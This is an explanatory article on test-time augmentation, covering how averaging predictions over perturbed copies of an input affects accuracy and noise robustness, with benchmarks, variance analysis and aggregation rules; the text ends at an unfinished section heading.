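# Test-time augmentation: combining predictions over perturbed inputs to resist input noise

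## What are test-time augmentation and input noise?

Test-time augmentation is a way to get a more reliable answer from a machine-learning model without retraining it. A program makes several slightly changed copies of an input, runs the model on each copy and combines the outputs into one answer. Researchers developed the technique mainly for image classifiers and have since applied it to language models and to models that process images and text together. It is appealing partly because it may help when an input is damaged, such as a photograph taken in fog or a question typed in a hurry.

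An image classifier takes in pixel values and outputs a probability for each possible class. Given a photograph of a cat, it might output 0.7 for "cat", 0.2 for "fox" and small numbers for everything else. Its answer is the class with the highest probability. The probability of class y given input x is written p(y | x). A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for each token that could come next. A program picks the most likely token or draws one at random, weighted by the probabilities, then adds it to the text and runs the model again until the answer is complete. In both kinds of model, a small change to x shifts the probabilities, sometimes enough to change the answer.

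### The recipe

The method has three steps: perturb, predict, aggregate. First a program applies K small changes, t₁ to t_K, to the input x. The model then makes a prediction for each perturbed copy. Finally an aggregation rule merges the predictions, most often by taking the mean:

$$\bar{p}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} p(y \mid t_i(x))$$

The answer is the class with the highest average probability. *MEMO* (Zhang, Levine and Finn, 2021) gives the same formula for perturbations drawn at random from a fixed set. K is often small. For example, *Exploiting Test-Time Augmentation in Federated Learning for Brain Tumor MRI Classification* (2026) used ten copies of each scan.

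Suppose a classifier mislabels a dim photograph of a cat, giving 0.45 to "cat" and 0.55 to "fox". A program makes mirrored, slightly cropped and brightened copies, and the model gives "cat" 0.60, 0.70 and 0.40 on them. The mean of these three scores is about 0.57, so the combined answer is "cat", even though the model still gets the brightened copy wrong.

A language model's outputs are usually written answers, so a majority vote replaces the mean. Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) illustrate this in *Test-Time Augmentation for LLMs* with a question about the capital of France. One copy is worded as a question about which city serves as France's capital, and another as an instruction to name the capital city of France. The model answers each copy in a separate run, and the most common answer becomes the final one, with ties broken at random. Misspelling a word in the question ("Frnace")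 is another way to make a copy.

The perturbations must not change the correct answer. For example, mirroring is safe for a photo of a cat but not for a left-turn sign, which would become a right-turn sign. Test-time augmentation also takes more compute, since K copies require K runs of the model. An ensemble, which runs several separately trained models on the same input, uses a similar amount of compute at test time but also requires the extra models.

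Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) made early and influential use of test-time augmentation in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the paper behind the classifier now called AlexNet. They averaged its predictions over five crops of each image, taken from the four corners and the centre, and the mirror images of those crops. This procedure is called ten-crop evaluation, while test-time augmentation is a broader term that also covers perturbations other than crops.

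Test-time augmentation is still in use. *DINOv3* (2025), a paper on a large general-purpose image model, reports that running its object detector at several image resolutions raised the score on the COCO benchmark from 65.6 to 66.1. On ADE20k, a benchmark for labelling every pixel, the same kind of averaging raised the score from 62.6 to 63.0. These gains are small and require several times the computation, but they are worth having at the top of a leaderboard. They are also not guaranteed. *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better* (2026) disputes the method's reputation as a "free lunch" with results on medical images.

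### Three methods that are easy to confuse with it

Augmentation during training uses the same crops, flips and colour changes to teach the model. The training program shows the model altered pictures with their correct labels and adjusts the weights (the model's learned numbers) until it gives the right label for all of them. At test time there is no label and the weights stay unchanged. The two methods can be used together, and training on flipped images is one reason a model can handle a flipped copy at test time. But as Zhang and colleagues point out, a model that learned to ignore a change in lighting on its training images may not ignore it on images unlike those.

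Test-time adaptation is easier to confuse with test-time augmentation, because both are abbreviated TTA. Liang, He and Tan (2023), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts*, define it as adapting a trained model to unlabelled test data before it makes predictions. Xiao and Snoek (2024), in *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time*, cover more than 400 papers and sort them by whether the model, the inference procedure, the normalization, the sample or the prompt changes. Some papers mix the two names. For example, *StableTTA* (2026) has "test-time adaptation" in its subtitle but uses "TTA" in its background section for averaging over augmented images.

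MEMO is a borderline case of test-time augmentation. It averages the model's predictions over perturbed copies of the input, as test-time augmentation does, but uses the average as a training signal instead of as the answer. It computes the entropy of the average, which is high when the probability is spread over many classes and low when it is concentrated on one. A single training step then changes all the model's weights to lower this entropy, and the updated model classifies the original, unperturbed input. Other methods leave the weights alone and update the prompt. *Adapting Vision-Language Models Without Labels* (2025) describes one such method, test-time prompt tuning, for models such as CLIP that classify an image by comparing it with text descriptions. The method adjusts the text to lower the entropy of the average prediction over the copies on which the model is more confident.

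Self-consistency is the language-model method most similar to test-time augmentation. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced it for questions on which a model writes out its reasoning before answering. A program samples several lines of reasoning from the same prompt, discards the reasoning and takes a majority vote over the final answers. With 40 samples per question, the accuracy of the language model PaLM-540B rose from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. All the variety comes from random sampling of tokens because the input never changes, so if a question is badly misspelt, all 40 samples start from the same misspelling. Test-time augmentation varies the input, and if the program also samples at random, as Kozodoi and colleagues do, the vote includes both kinds of variety.

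### Corruption and attack

"Noise" can mean either corruption or adversarial examples, which require different tests. Corruption is damage that isn't intended to mislead the model, such as sensor noise, motion blur or a typo. An adversarial example is an input that an opponent has altered, within some limit, to make the model fail. For images, the limit is often a maximum change to any pixel, small enough that a person would hardly notice. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions*, add that effective adversarial noise depends on knowledge of a specific model, whereas fog affects images regardless of the model used.

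In test-time augmentation, a perturbation is a change the defender makes to the input, which distinguishes it from either of these. Grain in a photo taken in a dark room is corruption, but the same grain is a perturbation if the defender adds it to make an altered copy.

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, put the difference between corruption and attack in terms of averages and worst cases. Write f(x) for the classifier's answer, y for the correct one and C for a collection of corruptions. Robustness to corruption is the average accuracy over that collection:

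$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\big[\,P(f(c(x)) = y)\,\big]$$

Robustness to attack, taken image by image, is the share of images on which the classifier stays right for every allowed change δ up to a size b:

$$P\big(f(x+\delta) = y \ \text{ for all } \ \|\delta\|_p < b\big)$$

A model can do well on average and still fail in the worst case. If a classifier errs on exactly one of a thousand permitted changes to a photograph, its average accuracy on that photograph is 99.9%. Its worst-case accuracy is zero, because an opponent will use the one change that works. Random noise would rarely produce that change.

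To measure robustness to corruption, a tester damages a large set of images in known ways and counts the errors. To measure robustness to attack, the tester has to search for a damaging change, and failing to find one may only mean that the search was poor. Hendrycks and Dietterich observed that new attacks often defeated new defences quickly. Defences against attack therefore take other forms, such as adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked inputs, and randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over noisy copies of an input and attaches a proof to the result.

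A defence that fails against deliberate attacks can still make a model steadier under ordinary changes to its input. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested Adversarial Logit Pairing, a defence that attackers had already broken, on sequences of small images with slight changes between them. The defence cut the rate at which the classifier's answer flipped from one image to the next by 41%.

### Measuring corruption with ImageNet-C

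ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that has served as a standard test for classifiers. To make ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich applied 15 kinds of corruption to its validation images, each at five severities, giving 75 test conditions. The rules allow any extra training data but discourage training on the corruptions themselves, since the aim is to measure how well a model performs on corruptions it wasn't trained on. The table lists the four groups of corruptions, with the scores of ResNet-50, a widely used classifier trained on clean images.

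| Group | Corruption (ResNet-50's corruption error, %) | Everyday causes |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian (80), shot (82), impulse (83) | Low light, the discrete nature of light, bit errors |
| Blur | Defocus (75), frosted glass (89), motion (78), zoom (80) | Poor focus, textured windows, a moving camera |
| Weather | Snow (78), frost (75), fog (66), brightness (57) | Precipitation, ice on a lens, changing daylight |
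| Digital | Contrast (71), elastic distortion (85), pixelation (77), JPEG (77) | Lighting conditions, stretched image regions, enlargement, file compression |

Corruption error compares a model with AlexNet. For corruption c, the tester adds up the model's error rates E over the five severities s and divides by AlexNet's total:

$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

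The division corrects for the fact that some corruptions are much harder than others. AlexNet misclassifies 88.6% of images with Gaussian noise, averaged over the severities, but only 56.5% of images with altered brightness. ResNet-50's scores of 80% for noise and 57% for brightness therefore correspond to error rates of roughly 71% and 32%, compared with 23.9% on clean images. Mean corruption error is the average of the 15 scores, and lower is better. It is 100% for AlexNet by definition and 76.7% for ResNet-50.

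A model that improves on all images, including clean ones, will usually lower its mean corruption error without becoming any less sensitive to damage. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also report a relative version, which subtracts each model's clean error before dividing. By that measure ResNet-50 scores 105.0%, slightly worse than AlexNet. It makes fewer mistakes on damaged images than AlexNet does, but its accuracy starts higher on clean images and drops by more when they are damaged.

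The same problem applies to test-time augmentation. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that ten-crop evaluation made ResNet-50 more accurate, but mean corruption error improved no more than error on clean images did. They concluded that it helped accuracy but "not noticeably" robustness. This result covers only crops and reflections on one classifier, so other perturbations might do better. Still, a drop in error on noisy images is weak evidence of noise resistance until someone compares it with the drop on clean images.

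ImageNet-C also mostly fails to measure how models trained on web-scale data handle unfamiliar damage, though it still does so for older classifiers trained only on ImageNet. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched a vast collection of web images and easily found pictures with the same sorts of blur, noise and compression damage. Such a collection therefore exposes models to similar damage during training, and recent models' scores are clustering near the top. Li and colleagues built a replacement from six deliberately artificial distortions, including mosaics of smaller pictures and bent vertical lines, on which models' scores differ far more.

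The five-step scale may also be misleading, because damage that looks mild to a person can be severe for a model. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested vision-language models, which take an image and a question and write a reply, under 133 settings of 49 image changes. On MMBench, a set of questions that depend heavily on the picture, the lightest grade of glass blur lowered nine models' scores by an average of 8.1 percentage points, while the strongest grade of darkening lowered them by 1.6. The paper also reports each model's largest drop, since an average over many harmless settings can hide one that ruins the answers. Even the largest drop covers only a fixed list of changes, and an opponent could use others.

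### Noise in text

Text inputs also contain noise. People mistype, software that transcribes speech or scanned pages gets words or letters wrong, and punctuation goes missing. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) simulated typos based on the keyboard layouts of different languages and found that they noticeably reduced accuracy in both small and large models. Training a model to follow instructions improved its results on clean text but sometimes seemed to make it more vulnerable to typos.

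Other changes leave the spelling intact. *Token Constraint Decoding Improves Robustness on Question Answering for Large Language Models* (2025) reviews work on reordered words, obscure synonyms, grammatical errors and irrelevant sentences. Advanced models tolerate a misplaced comma fairly well, but adding an unrelated sentence to a mathematics problem can sharply raise the error rate. Rewording a question also counts as noise if the model answers one phrasing correctly and another incorrectly.

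Small errors can change the meaning of text more easily than slight blur changes the content of an image. A slightly blurred photo of a cat still shows a cat, but one wrong digit in a date can change what a question means, and then no method of combining answers can recover the original question. The perturbations added for test-time augmentation can also change the meaning, so they have to be limited. Kozodoi and colleagues give each word a 5% chance of being misspelled and allow at most ten misspellings per question, because more would harm comprehension and fewer would produce nearly identical copies.

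## Why can combining perturbed copies correct an error?

Combining perturbed copies can correct an error when the model's mistakes on them partly cancel out. In the earlier example, a classifier mislabelled a dim photograph of a cat but got two of its three copies right, so the average prediction was right. If the model had made the same mistake on all three copies, the average would have been wrong. The benefit depends on how much the errors on different copies have in common, which probability theory can make precise.

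The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any wrong class, and the answer is right if the margin is positive. The cat photograph had a margin of 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.10. Its copies had margins of 0.20, 0.40 and −0.20, which average 0.13. With two classes, the margin of the averaged scores equals the average of the margins, so the combined answer is right. With more classes, there is a separate margin between the correct class and each wrong class, and the combined answer is right if the averages of these margins are all positive.

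### Variance and correlation

Take a large collection of images and their copies. Suppose the margin has variance s² on every copy, and the margins of any two copies of the same image have correlation ρ. At ρ = 1 the copies of an image all have the same margin. At ρ = 0 they have no more in common than copies of different images. The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus the covariances of all the pairs. For K copies that makes K variances of s² and K(K − 1) covariances of ρs², so the average margin has variance

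$$\frac{1}{K^2}\Big(Ks^2 + K(K-1)\rho s^2\Big) = s^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}\right)$$

Extra copies shrink the second term towards zero but don't change the first, so the variance never drops below ρs². If ρ is 0.5, eight copies reduce the variance to 56% of s², and a million copies reduce it to 50%. Eight uncorrelated copies would reduce it to 12.5%.

This floor matters for input noise because the corruption is in the image before the program makes any copies. If fog hides a cat's ears, it hides them in the mirrored and brightened copies too. Averaging over eight separate photographs of the cat would remove most of the effect of sensor noise, because the noise differs in each photograph, but eight copies of one photograph all carry the same noise. The correlation is still usually below 1, since a slight blur can soften grain and a crop can leave out a smudge on the lens.

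The formula is consistent with a result in *RiSE* (2026), a paper on locating forged text in images, where the average over independent copies approaches its long-run value at a rate of one over the square root of the number of copies, with no floor. *RiSE* considers one fixed image, so only the random choice of perturbation varies, and averaging can remove all of that variation. The long-run value may still be wrong for that image, and ρs² measures how much this value varies from image to image. Random forests, which average many decision trees trained on the same data, have a similar limit. *Random Forests as Statistical Procedures* (O'Connell, 2026) derives an exact formula for their variance, in which a term for the dependence between trees remains even with infinitely many trees.

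To convert variance into error rates, we can assume the margins are normally distributed with mean 0.5, standard deviation 1 and ρ = 0.5. The error rate is the probability that the average margin is below zero. The last column uses a mean of −0.5 instead.

| Copies | Standard deviation of the average margin | Error rate, mean margin 0.5 | Error rate, mean margin −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 30.9% | 69.1% |
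| 2 | 0.87 | 28.2% | 71.8% |
| 4 | 0.79 | 26.4% | 73.6% |
| 8 | 0.75 | 25.2% | 74.8% |
| No limit | 0.71 | 24.0% | 76.0% |

Most of the gain comes from the first eight copies, which lower the error rate by 5.7 percentage points. Adding more can lower it by at most another 1.2 points. Correlation has a larger effect than the number of copies. With eight copies, the error rate would be 7.9% at ρ = 0 and 30.0% at ρ = 0.9, which is barely better than with a single copy.

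The net gain includes both corrections and new errors. With a mean of 0.5 and unlimited copies, averaging corrects the answer on about 14% of images and spoils it on about 7%, compared with using one random copy. On the spoiled images, the single copy was one of the minority that the model gets right. Real classifiers show a similar mix. *Better Aggregation in Test-Time Augmentation* (Shanmugam, Blalock and colleagues, 2020) reports that a little over a third of the labels that averaging changed for one ImageNet classifier ended up wrong, even though overall accuracy rose.

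In the last column of the table, the model is usually wrong, and averaging makes it wrong more often. Averaging reduces the variance exactly as before, but the margins now gather around a value on the wrong side of zero. A single copy sometimes gives the right answer by luck, and averaging makes this less likely. Statisticians call this kind of systematic error bias, and averaging more copies doesn't reduce it.

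In *Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?*, Mattei and Garreau (2023) prove a general version of this for independent predictions drawn from the same distribution, such as predictions on random perturbations of one image. Under some technical conditions, once there are enough predictions, adding more lowers the chance of error if their long-run average gives the right class, and raises the chance of error if that average ranks the right class last. They illustrate this with a small neural network that distinguishes melanomas from benign growths. They varied its predictions by switching off random parts of the network rather than by perturbing the image, but the theorem applies to both. Accuracy over the whole test set followed no clear trend as the number of predictions grew, but it rose on the images where the long-run average was right and fell on those where it was wrong.

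Checking whether averaging steadies a language model is harder. Kozodoi and colleagues report that the standard deviation of accuracy across questions fell on every benchmark except HLE, an exam so hard that their model scored about 3%. There it rose from 17.06% to 19.00% when they reworded the questions. They suggest that rewording adds variation without helping on questions the model can't answer, but a simpler explanation is that the standard deviation depends only on the score. If each answer counts as 0 or 1 and a share p of them is right, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which is 17.06% for a score of 3% and 19.00% for a score of 3.75%. The rise therefore probably reflects a slightly better score, and this measure can't show how much the answers to different copies vary.

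### Accuracy and diversity

Another way to analyse averaging is to compare the error of the combined prediction with the errors of its parts. Kimura (2024), in *Understanding Test-Time Augmentation*, does this for squared error, the squared distance between a prediction and the correct value. Write y for the correct value, hᵢ for the prediction on copy i and h̄ for the average prediction. Then

$$(y-\bar h)^2 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(y-h_i)^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(h_i-\bar h)^2$$

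The first term on the right is the mean squared error of the copies. The second, which Kimura calls ambiguity, measures how far the predictions spread around their average. Because the ambiguity is subtracted and can't be negative, the squared error of the average prediction is never larger than the mean squared error of the copies. For the three copies of the cat photograph, the correct value is 1 and the predictions are 0.60, 0.70 and 0.40. Their mean squared error is 0.203 and their ambiguity is 0.016, so the squared error of their average is 0.188 (all figures rounded).

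Kimura also proves that averaging predictions over m copies divides the expected squared error by m, but only if the errors have mean zero and are uncorrelated. These strong assumptions rule out systematic mistakes and set the correlation ρ to zero. Kimura acknowledges that the correlations will be very high in practice because every prediction comes from the same model.

*Can One-Shot Test-Time Data Augmentation Help with Generalization?* (Bai, Shu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to votes. The two classes are labelled −1 and 1. Let f be the model's vote on the original image, f_A its vote on one perturbed copy and y the correct label. The combined prediction is g = (f + f_A)/2, which is 0 if the votes disagree. The loss is a quarter of the expected squared error, R(g) = ¼E[(g − y)²], so a right answer contributes 0 and a wrong one contributes 1.

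The derivation takes only a few lines, because the squares of f, f_A and y all equal 1. Expanding the square for the original image alone gives

$$R(f) = \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{2}E[fy]$$

Expanding it for the combined prediction gives

$$R(g) = \tfrac{1}{8}\big(1+E[f f_A]\big) - \tfrac{1}{4}E[fy] - \tfrac{1}{4}E[f_A y] + \tfrac{1}{4}$$

Subtracting the first from the second leaves

$$R(g)-R(f) = \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{4}\big(E[fy]-E[f_A y]\big)}_{\text{accuracy gap}} + \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{8}\big(E[f f_A]-1\big)}_{\text{diversity term}}$$

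The accuracy gap is positive, and so adds to the loss, if the model does worse on the copy than on the original. The diversity term is zero if the two votes always agree and negative otherwise. If the model errs at rate e on the original and e_A on the copy, and the votes disagree at rate d, the two terms sum to a change in loss of (e_A − e)/2 − d/4. Combining the votes therefore lowers the loss only if d is more than twice e_A − e.

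Suppose the model errs on 30% of originals and 30% of copies, and the votes disagree on 20% of images. Both votes are then wrong on 20% of images and right on 60%. The formula gives a loss of 0.30 − 0.20/4 = 0.25. Counting directly gives the same loss, since the images on which both votes are wrong contribute 0.20 and the ties contribute 0.20/4 = 0.05.

However, the improvement comes entirely from the way squared loss treats ties. A tie gives a prediction of 0, which has a loss of ¼, but a classifier has to name a class, and a coin toss between the two is wrong half the time. Counting ties at ½ gives an error rate of 0.20 + 0.10 = 30%, the same as before. In general, two votes with a coin toss for ties have an error rate of (e + e_A)/2, however often they disagree. If the copy is harder to classify than the original, this is higher than the original's error rate. Settling every tie in favour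 of the original doesn't help either, since the answer is then always the original's.

Diversity can lower the ordinary error rate if there is a better way to settle ties, such as averaging probabilities or adding a third vote. Averaging helps because a confident right answer can outweigh a hesitant wrong one. With three independent votes that are each wrong 30% of the time, the majority is wrong 21.6% of the time, since it fails whenever at least two votes are wrong. Bai and colleagues also mention the chance that all m independent votes are wrong, which is the single error rate raised to the power m. That gives 2.7% here, but it is not the error rate of a majority vote. Mattei and Garreau credit Condorcet with noticing the problem with even numbers of votes in 1785, while studying juries.

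Kimura's inequality also doesn't show whether averaging beats the model's prediction on the unperturbed image, which is what a user wants to know. It only compares the error of the average with the mean error of the copies. Suppose a model gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the original but 0.3 and 0.5 on two copies. The average, 0.4, has a squared error of 0.36, which is below the copies' mean of 0.37 but far above the original's 0.01.

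Closing this gap requires an assumption about the data. *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation* (2019) assumes exact invariance, meaning that a perturbed image is as likely to occur as an unperturbed one. An original image is then statistically equivalent to a perturbed copy, so results about copies also apply to it. The paper proves that a prediction's variance is the sum of the variance between images and the variance between copies of one image, and that averaging over all perturbations removes only the second. Averaging doesn't change the mean prediction over the whole population, so it adds no bias overall. These parts of the result also hold for crops, even though crops can't be undone.

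*On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* (Lyle, van der Wilk and colleagues, 2020) reaches a similar conclusion for convex losses, for which the penalty on an average prediction is never more than the average of the individual penalties. Squared error is convex, and so is cross-entropy, a common penalty for giving the correct class a low probability. Under exact invariance, averaging over all the perturbations never gives a higher expected loss than using the original input alone. The ordinary error rate isn't convex, so averaging can improve a model's probabilities without making its answers more accurate.

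Exact invariance requires perturbed copies to be as likely as the originals, in addition to keeping the same label. An upside-down shoe is still a shoe, but if nearly all the photographs in a collection show upright shoes, upside-down copies are less likely than the originals and the guarantee no longer applies. Mirror images of everyday objects come close to exact invariance. Copies with extra noise mostly don't, since they are noisier than the originals. *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better* describes a related assumption behind the method, that the average prediction over copies roughly matches the prediction on the clean image, and reports that this assumption systematically fails on small medical images.

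### A smoother decision boundary

Geometrically, each possible image is a point in a space with one dimension per pixel value. A classifier divides this space into regions, and the decision boundary is the surface where its answer changes. If the boundary is jagged, a photograph of a cat may fall in a sliver of "fox" inside a region of "cat". The perturbed copies are other points, and if most land outside the sliver, the combined answer is "cat". Averaging therefore replaces the original boundary with a smoother one.

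A one-dimensional example shows how narrow a region must be for voting to remove it. Suppose a classifier outputs "fox" on a strip of a line and "cat" everywhere else, and we make copies of an image by adding normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. If the strip is 0.4σ wide and the image is at its centre, about 16% of the copies stay inside the strip, so "cat" wins the vote. "Fox" wins at the centre only if the strip is wider than about 1.35σ. Any narrower strip disappears entirely from the combined classifier. This corrects an error if "fox" was wrong there, but it also removes narrow strips where the classifier was right. Stronger perturbations remove wider strips of both kinds.

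For Gaussian noise there is a limit on how steep the averaged score can be. *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing* (2023) uses a formula for the slope of the averaged score h̃ in any direction v, where v has length 1, δ is the noise and h is the original score:

$$v^{\top}\nabla \tilde h(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,E\big[(v^{\top}\delta)\,h(x+\delta)\big]$$

If h lies between 0 and 1, the right-hand side is largest when h is 1 wherever the noise has a positive component along v and 0 elsewhere. The slope is then 1/(σ√(2π)), or about 0.4/σ. The averaged score can't change faster than this as the input moves, even where the original score jumps. Randomized smoothing derives its certified radius from a bound of this kind. The bound applies to the exact average over all possible noise, which a few copies can only estimate, and it doesn't cover flips or crops.

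It is less clear how jagged real boundaries are. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) measures a boundary's curvature by the largest ball that can touch it from inside a region, where a smaller ball means a sharper bend. It then relates this curvature to robustness to random noise. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (2018) cites earlier experiments in which the boundaries of deep networks were roughly flat along random directions.

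A vote over copies with symmetric noise can't change the answer near a perfectly flat decision boundary. If an image lies on the "fox" side, more than half of its noisy copies do too. Small amounts of random pixel noise may therefore correct few errors in networks with nearly flat boundaries. Crops, flips and changes of brightness move an image much further and in particular directions, so we can infer little about their effect from flatness along random directions.

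An image's distance from the boundary also limits what averaging can correct. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, work with logits, the raw scores that a classifier converts into probabilities. Let γ be the gap between the highest and second-highest logits on the original image, and let Δ be the vector of changes that a perturbation makes to all the logits. For the answer to change, the leading logit and a rival must together close the gap, so the sizes of their two changes must add up to at least γ. Two numbers whose squares add up to at most ‖Δ‖² have a sum of at most √2‖Δ‖. A perturbation can therefore change the answer only if

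$$\gamma \le \sqrt{2}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert$$

If the same class has the highest score on every copy, averaging can't change the answer. A confident mistake, where the wrong class leads by a large gap, therefore survives mild perturbations. Kalita and Singh found many such "stable but wrong" predictions in models trained on retinal scans. Averaging is better suited to errors near the decision boundary, where corruption has pushed the image only slightly to the wrong side.

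### Conditions for a gain

Averaging corrects more errors than it causes only when the perturbations don't change the correct label, the model remains accurate on the perturbed copies, and its errors differ from copy to copy.

A perturbation can make a label no longer fit an image, even if the picture stays clear. Shanmugam and colleagues found that crops favour small or off-centre objects, so averaging changed the prediction for a photograph labelled "palace" to "dome". The photograph does contain a dome, but ImageNet allows only one label. Several crops can shift the prediction the same way, so adding more of them strengthens the bias. The same bias helps when the official label is the smaller object.

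Zhang and colleagues warned that a model may handle a perturbation on familiar images but not on others. Lyle and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits rotated by multiples of 90 degrees. Its predictions became steadier under rotations of new digits but less steady under rotations of clothing pictures. Cropping a foggy photograph could also make a model's predictions less steady.

If a model ignores a perturbation completely, it makes the same error on every copy, so averaging changes nothing. Kimura cites evidence that the architectures least sensitive to perturbations also gain least from test-time augmentation. Adding similar copies doesn't help much either. In Kimura's simulation with random numbers, removing one copy left the error the same or lower in about 38% of trials when the correlation was 0.33. When the correlation was 0.99, this rose to about 49%, so the extra copy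 helped only about half the time.

Bai and colleagues' experiments show how hard it is to achieve both accuracy and diversity. Their model sorted pictures into five unfamiliar classes after seeing one labelled example of each. They added a second view of every picture and averaged the model's internal features rather than its votes, so the results bear on the general idea but don't directly test their formula. Accuracy was 63.3% with no second view. Ordinary edits such as rotations and colour changes lowered it to 57.9%. An image generator that redrew each picture using the original as a guide raised it to 67.1%. Without that guide, the redrawn pictures could drift away from the correct class, and accuracy fell to 53.9%. When the generator changed the picture only slightly, accuracy was 63.5%, about the same as with no second view.

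The best result, 78.0%, came when the second view was a different real photograph of the same class. This method isn't usable, because choosing that photograph requires already knowing the class. A separate photograph has its own lighting, pose and sensor noise, so its errors have less in common with those of the first than the errors of copies made from a single damaged image, which is all a program usually has.

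## Which perturbations are used on images, and how are predictions combined?

AlexNet averaged its predictions over crops and mirror images of each input, and the usual method is still close to this. Later work has added other perturbations, weighted the perturbed copies unequally and, for CLIP, discarded most of them before combining the predictions on the rest.

### Perturbations

Crops, flips and changes of scale alter a picture's framing but not its colours. Methods for CLIP usually crop at random. They keep between 8% and 100% of the image's area, resize each crop to the model's input size and sometimes mirror it. Small crops make the copies more varied, but some miss the object entirely.

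Changing brightness, contrast or colour does not affect the framing. Brightening can partly correct a dim photograph, but the program has no label indicating which way to adjust, so it usually makes both brighter and darker copies. Blur can soften grain but also removes fine detail, while added noise makes a noisy image noisier. Many methods mix several types of perturbation. For example, *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026) combines shifts and rotations with colour changes, Gaussian blur and Gaussian noise.

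AugMix, first developed for training, makes each copy by applying several short chains of simple edits to an image, mixing the results in random proportions and then mixing in the original. The copy is therefore varied but still resembles the original. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* that simple random crops sometimes worked as well as AugMix or better.

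A diffusion model, an image generator that turns noise into a picture step by step, can also make the copies. DiffTPT, a version of test-time prompt tuning, generates new pictures from the test image and, according to *Beyond Heuristic Prompting* (2026), removes those that differ too much from it. In *On the test-time zero-shot generalization of vision-language models*, Zanella and Ben Ayed (2024) compared random crops with an equally large mix of crops and generated pictures. With the mix, the average accuracy of prompt tuning rose from 62.4% to 62.7%, but the accuracy of their own method fell from 63.6% to 63.3%. Generating 63 pictures took about two minutes on a fast graphics processor, which is hard to justify for such small differences.

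### The 1S-DAug generator

Generated copies did better in the experiments of Bai and colleagues, whose method is called 1S-DAug. It makes each copy in three stages. The program first rotates the image by up to 20 degrees, stretches it by up to 20%, and shifts and tilts it slightly. It then adds noise. If x′ is the reshaped image, ε is standard Gaussian noise and η is the noise level, the result is approximately

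$$\sqrt{1-\eta^2}\;x' + \eta\,\varepsilon$$

At the default noise level of 0.7, the noised image is about 0.71x′ + 0.7ε, which hides most of the detail, including distortions from the first stage. Finally, a diffusion model guided by the original image removes the noise, so it fills in new details without losing the features that define the class. The classifier's features for the original get half the weight, and those for the generated copies share the other half.

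The main tests were few-shot problems with five new classes and one labelled example of each. The table gives the accuracy of FEAT, an existing few-shot classifier.

| Dataset | No copies | One copy | Two copies | Three copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniImageNet (everyday objects) | 63.3% | 67.1% | 69.0% | 69.3% |
| tieredImageNet (everyday objects) | 68.3% | 71.9% | 73.2% | – |
| CUB (bird species) | 51.1% | – | 61.6% | – |
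| Animals (animal faces) | 79.4% | – | 80.7% | – |

However, these gains come from copying the labelled examples as well as the test images. Bai and colleagues tested the two separately with another classifier, ProtoNet, which scored 60.0% on miniImageNet without copies. Copying only the test images, three times each, raised this to 60.3%, which is within the margin of error. Copying only the labelled examples three times raised it to 61.8%, and copying both raised it to 64.9%. Ordinary test-time augmentation perturbs only the test image, so the table overstates what 1S-DAug would add to a classifier that has already finished training. The generator also adds information from the vast number of pictures it was trained on. Each copy took 0.4 to 1.4 seconds to generate, depending on the noise level, although a faster sampler cut this to 0.23 seconds.

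### Rules for combining predictions

There are four common rules. A program can average the probabilities, average the logits, count one vote per copy, or choose the class with the highest score on any single copy. The rules often agree, but they don't have to. Suppose a classifier gives these probabilities for three copies of one photograph:

| | Cat | Fox | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
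| Copy 2 | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| Copy 3 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Average probability | 0.32 | **0.37** | 0.31 |
| Probability from average logits | 0.22 | 0.35 | **0.42** |
| Votes | **2** | 1 | 0 |
| Highest probability | 0.50 | **0.90** | 0.44 |

Voting gives "cat". Averaging the probabilities gives "fox", and so does taking the maximum. Averaging the logits gives "dog", even though the model doesn't rank "dog" first for any copy.

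This happens because a logit is the logarithm of a probability plus a constant that is the same for every class on that copy. Averaging logits is therefore equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the probabilities and rescaling so that they add up to 1:

$$\tilde p(y) \propto \left(\prod_{i=1}^{K} p(y \mid t_i(x))\right)^{1/K}$$

A single value near zero makes the product small, so the 0.01 on the third copy makes "cat" lose. This rule favours classes that are plausible on every copy. Averaging probabilities is less affected by one very low score, but one high-confidence prediction can outweigh two low-confidence ones. Voting ignores confidence, which helps if the model is often confident and wrong. The maximum relies on a single copy, so it has none of the variance reduction of averaging, and each extra copy adds another chance of a confident mistake.

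### Which perturbations deserve more weight?

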